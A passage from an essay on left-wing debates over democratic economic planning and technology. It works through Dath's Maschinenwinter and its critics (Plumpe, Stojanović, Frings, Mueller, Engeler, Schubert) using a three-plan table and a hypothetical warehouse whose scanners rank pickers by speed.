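| | Electricity for users | Steel for users | Electricity produced | Steel produced | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 70 | 50 | 100 | 60 | 220 |
| Plan B | 120 | 26 | 140 | 40 | 220 |
| Plan C | 70 | 31 | 90 | 40 | 170 |

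Plans A and B take the same amount of work. Plan C supplies 19 fewer units of steel than Plan A and gives people 50 hours of free time. All three are consistent, and a faster processor would not make any one of them the right answer, so somebody has to decide whether the free time is worth more than the steel.

### From a calculated plan to a democratic one

The steelworks' managers may exaggerate their needs, like the bakery that asks for too much flour. If they report that a unit of steel takes 0.6 units of electricity when it actually takes 0.5, Plan A will require about 106 units of electricity instead of 100, even though the computer has solved the equations correctly.

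Plumpe, drawing on the Hungarian economist János Kornai, writes that after Stalin's death and the uprisings in East Germany and Hungary, governments could no longer simply impose their plans on factories. They settled for "soft plans", with targets low enough for factories to be sure of their bonuses. Electricity meters would help with part of this problem by measuring what the steelworks actually use, but they can't measure how much less the steelworks would use if they tried harder.

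People could vote on Plans A, B and C because there are only three and each fits on one line of a table. With millions of goods, they would have to choose between a few complete plans or set broad priorities, and leave the details to others. Whoever drafts the options would then have a good deal of power, since nobody could vote for more free time if the planners never worked out Plan C.

The table also leaves out some work. When a power station runs at night, somebody has to look after the workers' children, but none of the three plans counts those hours. In *Von Ökonomiekritik zum Primat sozialer Kämpfe in modernen Planungsdebatten*, Stojanović (2022) makes this kind of criticism of planning debates that concentrate on technology, and mainly of the writer Evgeny Morozov. Morozov wants to replace markets with other ways of coordinating people and stresses who owns the "feedback infrastructure",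 the systems that produce data about what people want and do. Stojanović objects that he focuses on matching supply and demand and neglects the conditions in which people produce things and care for one another, and that he tacitly adopts the rational, independent individual of mainstream economics.

Stojanović would begin with collective planning in assemblies, like those of the feminist strike movement. An assembly can decide that looking after children counts as work and belongs in the plan, which no equation can do. It would still need the computer to work out how much steel the power stations require. But the people who do most of the caring may have the least time for meetings.

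The criticism applies only partly to Dath. When he spoke of the internet, he started from the people who work, and in *Maschinenwinter* he complained that old women could not get help to pay for a wheelchair. But when he treats saved labour as potential free time, he has to say whose labour he is counting, because the 50 hours in Plan C are worth less to somebody who spends them on unpaid care.

Correcting mistakes is harder still. In a market, Plumpe argues, a firm that bets on the wrong product usually harms mainly itself, unless the state rescues it. When the state plans everything, a failed investment calls the government's legitimacy into question, so officials have a reason not to admit it. Plumpe thinks that planning worked reasonably well while technology was stable, but that planners held on too long to methods that had once worked. The example has the same weakness, because the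 figure of 0.5 describes how people make steel today, and nobody can enter a figure for a process that hasn't been discovered.

Plumpe also relies on the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that the costs of running an organisation rise faster than its size, until it can no longer compete with a market. Plumpe sees the growing planning bureaucracies of the Eastern bloc as confirmation. He concludes that socialism without price-forming markets is impossible in principle, but his evidence can't support so strong a claim, because it comes from one-party states with the computers of their day. Coase's argument is also about relative costs, which technology can change. Computers have made both administration and trading cheaper, and it isn't obvious which has benefited more. Soft plans and the fear of admitting mistakes are more serious objections, because neither depends on how fast the computers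 are.

Groos's idea of a distributed planned economy is partly an answer to such problems. He builds on Saros's design, in which users' rankings direct resources to self-managing councils. Under that design, a steelworks council could try a new process without first persuading a ministry, and if the process failed, the other steelworks could carry on as before. That would limit the damage in much the way Plumpe thinks only private ownership can.

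People would still have to make some decisions together. They can rank lamps and heaters, but they can hardly rank a power station that will open in ten years and run for forty. They would also have to agree on a rule for allocating resources according to their rankings. A rule that gives everyone's ranking the same weight treats a hospital patient's need for electricity like a neighbour's wish for a heated pool. To give the patient priority, people would have to decide which needs count as urgent and who may certify them.

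## Technology critics on the German left and Dath's answer

Common ownership would let people decide what machines produce and for whom, but it might change much less for those who work with the machines all day. Many technology critics on the German left share Dath's view of the owners, yet they expect some of the harm machines do to continue under common ownership, because engineers have built it into the machines.

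### A warehouse under new owners

In a hypothetical warehouse, ten pickers fetch goods. Each carries a scanner that displays the next item and the shortest way to it. The software also times every pick, ranks the ten by speed and warns anyone who spends a week near the bottom. Under this pressure each picks 100 items an hour, and together they finish the day's 7,200 items in seven hours and twelve minutes. Without the ranking, each would pick 90 an hour and they would need eight hours.

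If the warehouse becomes common property, the route-finding remains useful because it still saves the pickers walking. Some of the timing also has to stay if planners calculate in labour time, as Cockshott and Cottrell propose, but a daily total is enough. At the slower pace, 80 hours for 7,200 items makes 40 seconds each, and the planners don't need to know that one picker took 35 seconds and another 48. The ranking exists to make people hurry. The ten pickers could delete it and work 48 minutes longer at a gentler pace, or seven fast pickers who want to go home early could outvote three slow ones and keep it.

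Dath's view fits the route-finding well. Common ownership would also give people the power to remove the ranking, but they would first have to recognise it as a problem, and it might be hard to separate from the rest of the software. If the software gives urgent orders to whoever has been fastest that week, it can't assign work without the personal records, and somebody has to redesign it.

Dath comes close to this case in a passage of *Maschinenwinter* that Gen-ethischer Informationsdienst quotes. He writes that people who don't want others to watch them should make sure that nobody rules them, instead of polemicising against chromosome tests and digital mini-cameras. Only freedom, he argues, can keep advances in the productive forces from turning into faster destruction and the loss of rights.

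This requires more than a change of owner. The three slow pickers are co-owners, but if the other seven outvote them on the ranking every time, they are still ruled by others. But it is incomplete as advice to people who are not yet free, because pickers who want to organise have to talk to one another, and a scanner that reports every two-minute pause makes that risky. They may have to fight the device before they win the freedom that would make it harmless.

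### Is technology innocent?

*Maschinenwinter* divided left-wing reviewers from the start. Georg Fülberth, reviewing it in the Marburger Echo, the local paper of the German Communist Party, thought it could become the Communist Manifesto of the twenty-first century (*Ein neues Kommunistisches Manifest*, 2008). He quoted Dath's demand that people free their machines so that the machines can free them in return.

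Schwerin, who reviewed the book for Gen-ethischer Informationsdienst, considers this way of thinking its main fault. He thinks Dath makes a very big leap in assuming that technology will serve people's liberation once they free it from oppressive relations of production. He finds it striking that Dath gives an opinion on almost everything else but leaves out nuclear power and genetically modified crops. He argues that the problems with such crops would be no smaller in an "association of free people", Marx's phrase for a society that holds its means of production in common.

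For example, pollen from a field of modified rapeseed can drift and fertilise the plants next door whether a company or a cooperative sowed the field. Common ownership helps by removing the seed company's interest in playing down this risk, but the risk remains. Free people could decide not to sow the crop, but they would then be judging the technology itself, which is what Schwerin wants.

Dath is more discriminating than the word "innocent" suggests. He calls in vitro fertilisation progress insofar as it has made it easier for women and men to control their own reproduction, but not insofar as it makes it easier to control other people for profit and domination. By that test the route-finding in the warehouse passes and the ranking fails, and this judgment can be made without waiting for socialism. But the test concerns only who controls whom, so it doesn't cover a danger like the pollen,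 which nobody uses to control anyone.

Schwerin partly agrees with Dath. He accepts that democratic decisions might be enough to govern the genetic testing of embryos before implantation, though he is more doubtful about selection during pregnancy. He finds Dath's comparison of technical development with biological evolution problematic, but likes that it avoids setting technology against nature or society. He sees science and technology as neither innocent natural objects nor the modern evil itself.

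According to Schwerin, the book attacks a scepticism about technology that draws on the Frankfurt School, Hans Jonas and Günther Anders and is especially common in Germany. The philosopher Anders thought that people could no longer keep up with what they made. Schwerin admits that Anders, too, is of little use for making history. Despite his quarrel with this tradition, Dath received the Günther Anders Prize for 2018, according to Vedder.

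### Knowledge that workers no longer have

In *Das Problem der Linken mit der Technik* ("The Left's Problem with Technology"), an article in the Marxist journal PROKLA, Christian Frings (2017) traces the problem to the capitalist workplace. Storing knowledge in machines would be harmless, he argues, if the people who work with them still had it. But the workplace hierarchy takes it away from them and gives it to planning offices, engineers and, in the end, universities. The workers then face their own collective knowledge as an alien power. Marx described this as an inversion in which the means of work employ the worker, and thought that modern machinery made it a tangible technical fact.

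The argument applies even to the warehouse's route-finding, which looks harmless. An experienced picker used to know where everything was and which aisle filled up with pallets at four o'clock. Since the scanners were introduced, a newcomer can start after an hour's training, and the owner can replace anybody. If the ten workers took over the building and the servers, they would still have to follow the scanner's routes, because the people who understand the program work somewhere else.

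Frings rejects the view, roughly Dath's, that domination lies only in how people use a technology. He also rejects the opposite view, that technology has good or bad powers of its own. He writes that both optimists and pessimists credit machines with superhuman abilities, as believers do with a religious fetish. In the mid-1980s he had to smuggle his first PC into a squat in a plain box, because the residents' assembly would not have tolerated such "pig technology". Barely ten years later, the same people were queuing for him to set up their email.

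He adds that workers never lose all their knowledge. Manufacturers advertised a nineteenth-century spinning machine called the self-actor as almost fully automatic, and Marx believed a writer who had relied on their brochures. Later research showed that the machine was productive only because its operators knew how to run it. This knowledge gives workers power over machinery that is supposed to control them. Frings also reads network disruptions as possible forerunners of collective struggles, citing a simple hack that cut almost a million Deutsche Telekom customers off the internet in November 2016. This example is weaker, because a lone hacker can exploit the fragility of networks as easily as a trade union can.

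Frings answers Dath directly in a footnote. Dath had worried in 2008 that people who criticise natural science as "bourgeois" might cynically overlook how many lives depend on it. Frings replies that his criticism does not make science any less effective, just as Marx knew that his critique of economic categories would not make them disappear in practice. This is a fair reply, since a time study that splits picking into walking, reaching and scanning can be accurate even if it leaves out the strain on the picker's back.

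The dispute between them is therefore about the division of labour. The cover text of *Maschinenwinter* asks whether people can keep the modern division of labour but lose the hierarchies, dependencies and injustice that come with it. Dath told Der Spiegel that he would keep it. To lose the hierarchies, the pickers would need to learn how the program works and get the right to change it, and some of the hours that machines save would have to be spent on that learning. Dath's remarks on machines and ownership commit him to wanting this, but they don't settle who would do it or how. Fülberth quotes him as saying that masters and servants are both, morally speaking, less than human beings, and that this is reason enough to abolish them. This is a moral argument, although Dath declares early in the book that morality is not his point. It applies to a workplace where a few people write the instructions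 and the rest carry them out.

Frings thinks a radical critique of technology can come only from people who form themselves in common struggles, and he declines to draft it for them. This gives little help to a warehouse council that must soon decide which functions to keep. Dath's test, whether a technique helps people control their own lives or other people's, is cruder but can be used immediately. The two agree on the aim. Frings wants people to reappropriate the productive forces jointly and consciously, which is close to storming machines in order to possess them, provided that people take over the knowledge along with the equipment.

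### Breaking machines

Gavin Mueller, who teaches media studies in Amsterdam, defends the machine breakers whom Dath mocks. His book was published in German in 2022 as *Maschinenstürmer*, and Kern (2023) attacked it in the left-wing weekly Jungle World in *Weberaufstand der Kulturwissenschaft* ("Cultural Studies' Weavers' Revolt"). According to Peter Kern, Mueller blames technological development for turning society into total surveillance capitalism, with the computer as the highest stage, and wants a movement in the spirit of the Luddites. Kern is hostile to the book, so it may be subtler than his summary.

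Kern replies that Marx called it a "stupidity" to fight machinery itself. The quotation is genuine, but in *Capital* Marx is criticizing bourgeois economists, who avoid criticism of how capitalists use machines by accusing the critics of this stupidity. Marx disagreed with the machine breakers, but he saw how convenient the accusation was, and left-wing defenders of technology can misuse it in the same way. Schwerin similarly complains that the charge of wanting to return to the Stone Age is mostly untrue.

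Kern's complaint that Mueller doesn't differentiate is a better argument. Mueller says that computers have plunged surgery into crisis because future surgeons no longer develop nimble fingers. Kern counters that, according to specialists, robotics turns a mediocre surgeon into a very good one. These claims could both be true, since a robot can improve operations while giving future surgeons less practice at operating without it. Settling the matter would require comparing results, including those when the robot fails.

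Dath agrees with Mueller that companies automate to replace labour, and that the public debate lacks a counterweight to the effusive praise of AI. He also praises Mueller's passage on the right to repair. Manufacturers earn more when a broken device isn't worth mending, so they save on spare parts and technicians and sell a new one. Here the owners' interest has shaped the product and the service around it, as the critics say. But the example is awkward for both Mueller and Dath, because a law can change that without smashing anything or expropriating the manufacturer. The European Union adopted a directive on repair in 2024.

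Dath makes his own case against machine-breaking in *Maschinenwinter*. He gives practical support only to forms of anti-capitalism that don't want to restore pre-capitalist conditions, and he rejects rebellions that "stink" of the village community, native soil or the age before a developed division of labour. One chapter is called "Kaputtmachen" ("Breaking Things"), and another is about the "essence of technology", a phrase made famous by the philosopher Martin Heidegger (Kern thinks Mueller is closer to Heidegger than to Marx). The next chapter is "Rückwärts nimmer" ("Never Backwards"), half of a slogan used by the East German leader Erich Honecker.

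He put it more mildly in 2018, when he said in *Marx and the power of the internet* that many left-leaning theories today seem to be about levelling down: "we all get a little poorer and help each other." He said that Marx wanted to build on the progress already made, and that only capitalism had made humanity rich enough to ask how it wants to live.

This is a valid objection to anyone who would do without machines altogether. A society that gave up its power stations and hospital equipment would have more work to do and less to share. But Dath named no theory, and his remark doesn't apply to Frings and Schwerin, neither of whom asks people to become poorer. It hardly applies to the warehouse either. If the pickers delete the ranking and keep the route-finding, they handle the same 7,200 items and give up 48 minutes of free time for a bearable pace. People rich enough to ask how they want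 to live might well choose to do that.

Not all of today's Luddites want to do without machines, either. In *KI und Macht* ("AI and Power"), a talk he gave in Bremen in January 2026, Geuter complains that the usual story makes the Luddites look like the Amish. He says his own job is to examine new and old technologies to see whether one can do something interesting with them. The historical Luddites could be selective too. In Nottinghamshire they broke some employers' knitting frames and spared those of others who paid the customary rates.

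Malte Engeler extends the argument to AI. In *Künstliche Intelligenz*, an essay in the left-leaning daily taz, Engeler (2026) calls on left-wing movements to follow the Luddites and target AI in its physical and immaterial forms. He holds that AI is incompatible with emancipated and free societies, and that this is intentional, not a design flaw. If he is right, common ownership of AI would not solve the problem, and Dath's answer would fail completely.

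Like Marx and Dath, however, Engeler distinguishes machines from their capitalist use, describing the Luddites as protesting against the capitalist use of new looms. To condemn AI as such, Engeler would need to find a feature that every AI system has and that makes people less free whoever owns the system. Such a feature is hard to find, because AI includes both programs that rank warehouse workers and programs that help doctors read scans. The builders' intentions are not such a feature, because people can put a technology to other uses. The American military paid for much of the early internet, as Dath points out, and people have since used it for purposes the military never intended. Engeler has a much better case against particular systems, such as a program that a company trains to spot workers who are about to organise, which it is hard to imagine a free society wanting.

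The sociologist Werner Seppmann made a more cautious argument. In an interview on the labour news site LabourNet (2016), he described information technologies as machines of surveillance and control and called the computer "capitalistically shaped". He said one has to examine what these technologies do to people now, at work and in everyday life, before discussing how they might liberate them. This is a useful warning because the idea of the implex directs attention to what a technology could do, and the pickers also need to know how the ranking affects them now.

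### Critical theory and the habit of thinking

The Frankfurt School philosophers Max Horkheimer and Theodor W. Adorno suspected reason itself. In the 1940s Horkheimer argued that modern thinking had become an instrument for finding the most efficient means to any given end, and was no longer used to judge whether the end was reasonable. He compared it to a machine that has thrown out its pilot and races on blindly. A warehouse council could make the same mistake without any capitalist. If it measures success by items per hour, it will get very good at raising that figure and will come to see slow pickers as an error to correct.

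Dath wants to convince people that capitalism is unreasonable, so he needs a kind of reason that can judge ends. He knows the Frankfurt argument. Vedder finds Horkheimer and Adorno's *Dialectic of Enlightenment* in the background of Dath's *Die salzweißen Augen* (2005), a novel in letters about drastic art. The letters define such art as the aesthetic remnant of the Enlightenment after its political defeat. This definition comes from a fictional writer and doesn't prove what Dath thinks, but it is compatible with his Marxism, because people who have lost a political fight can take it up again, whereas winning would not help if reason itself were at fault.

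Alexander Schubert shows that critical theory doesn't have to be hostile to machines. In *Kritische Theorie und künstliche Intelligenz*, an essay in the online journal Kritiknetz, Schubert (2026) calls Horkheimer's critique one-sided and undialectical. He argues that Horkheimer largely ignored what instrumental thinking has contributed to knowledge, freedom, the productive forces and medicine. He is equally critical of present-day colleagues such as Günther Mensching, who sees digitalisation as reason's fall from grace. Schubert doesn't deny the dangers of surveillance, but he thinks critics can influence AI only if they understand how it works and help develop it. Dath could agree with most of this.

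Schubert's own worry is harder for Dath to answer. People acquire intelligence through habit, education and life with others, and they can lose abilities they stop using. AI makes knowledge available to more and more people, but in a ready-made form that seems objective, so they may stop doubting it and stop thinking for themselves. This could happen without any owner intending it, even with a good assistant that belongs to everyone and does what people ask.

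That would be a serious problem for democratic planning. People choosing between Plans A, B and C could let an assistant read the plans and recommend one. After a few years, they might no longer be able to tell when it had left out the plan that offered more free time. Dath's shorter working week would at least give them time to check.
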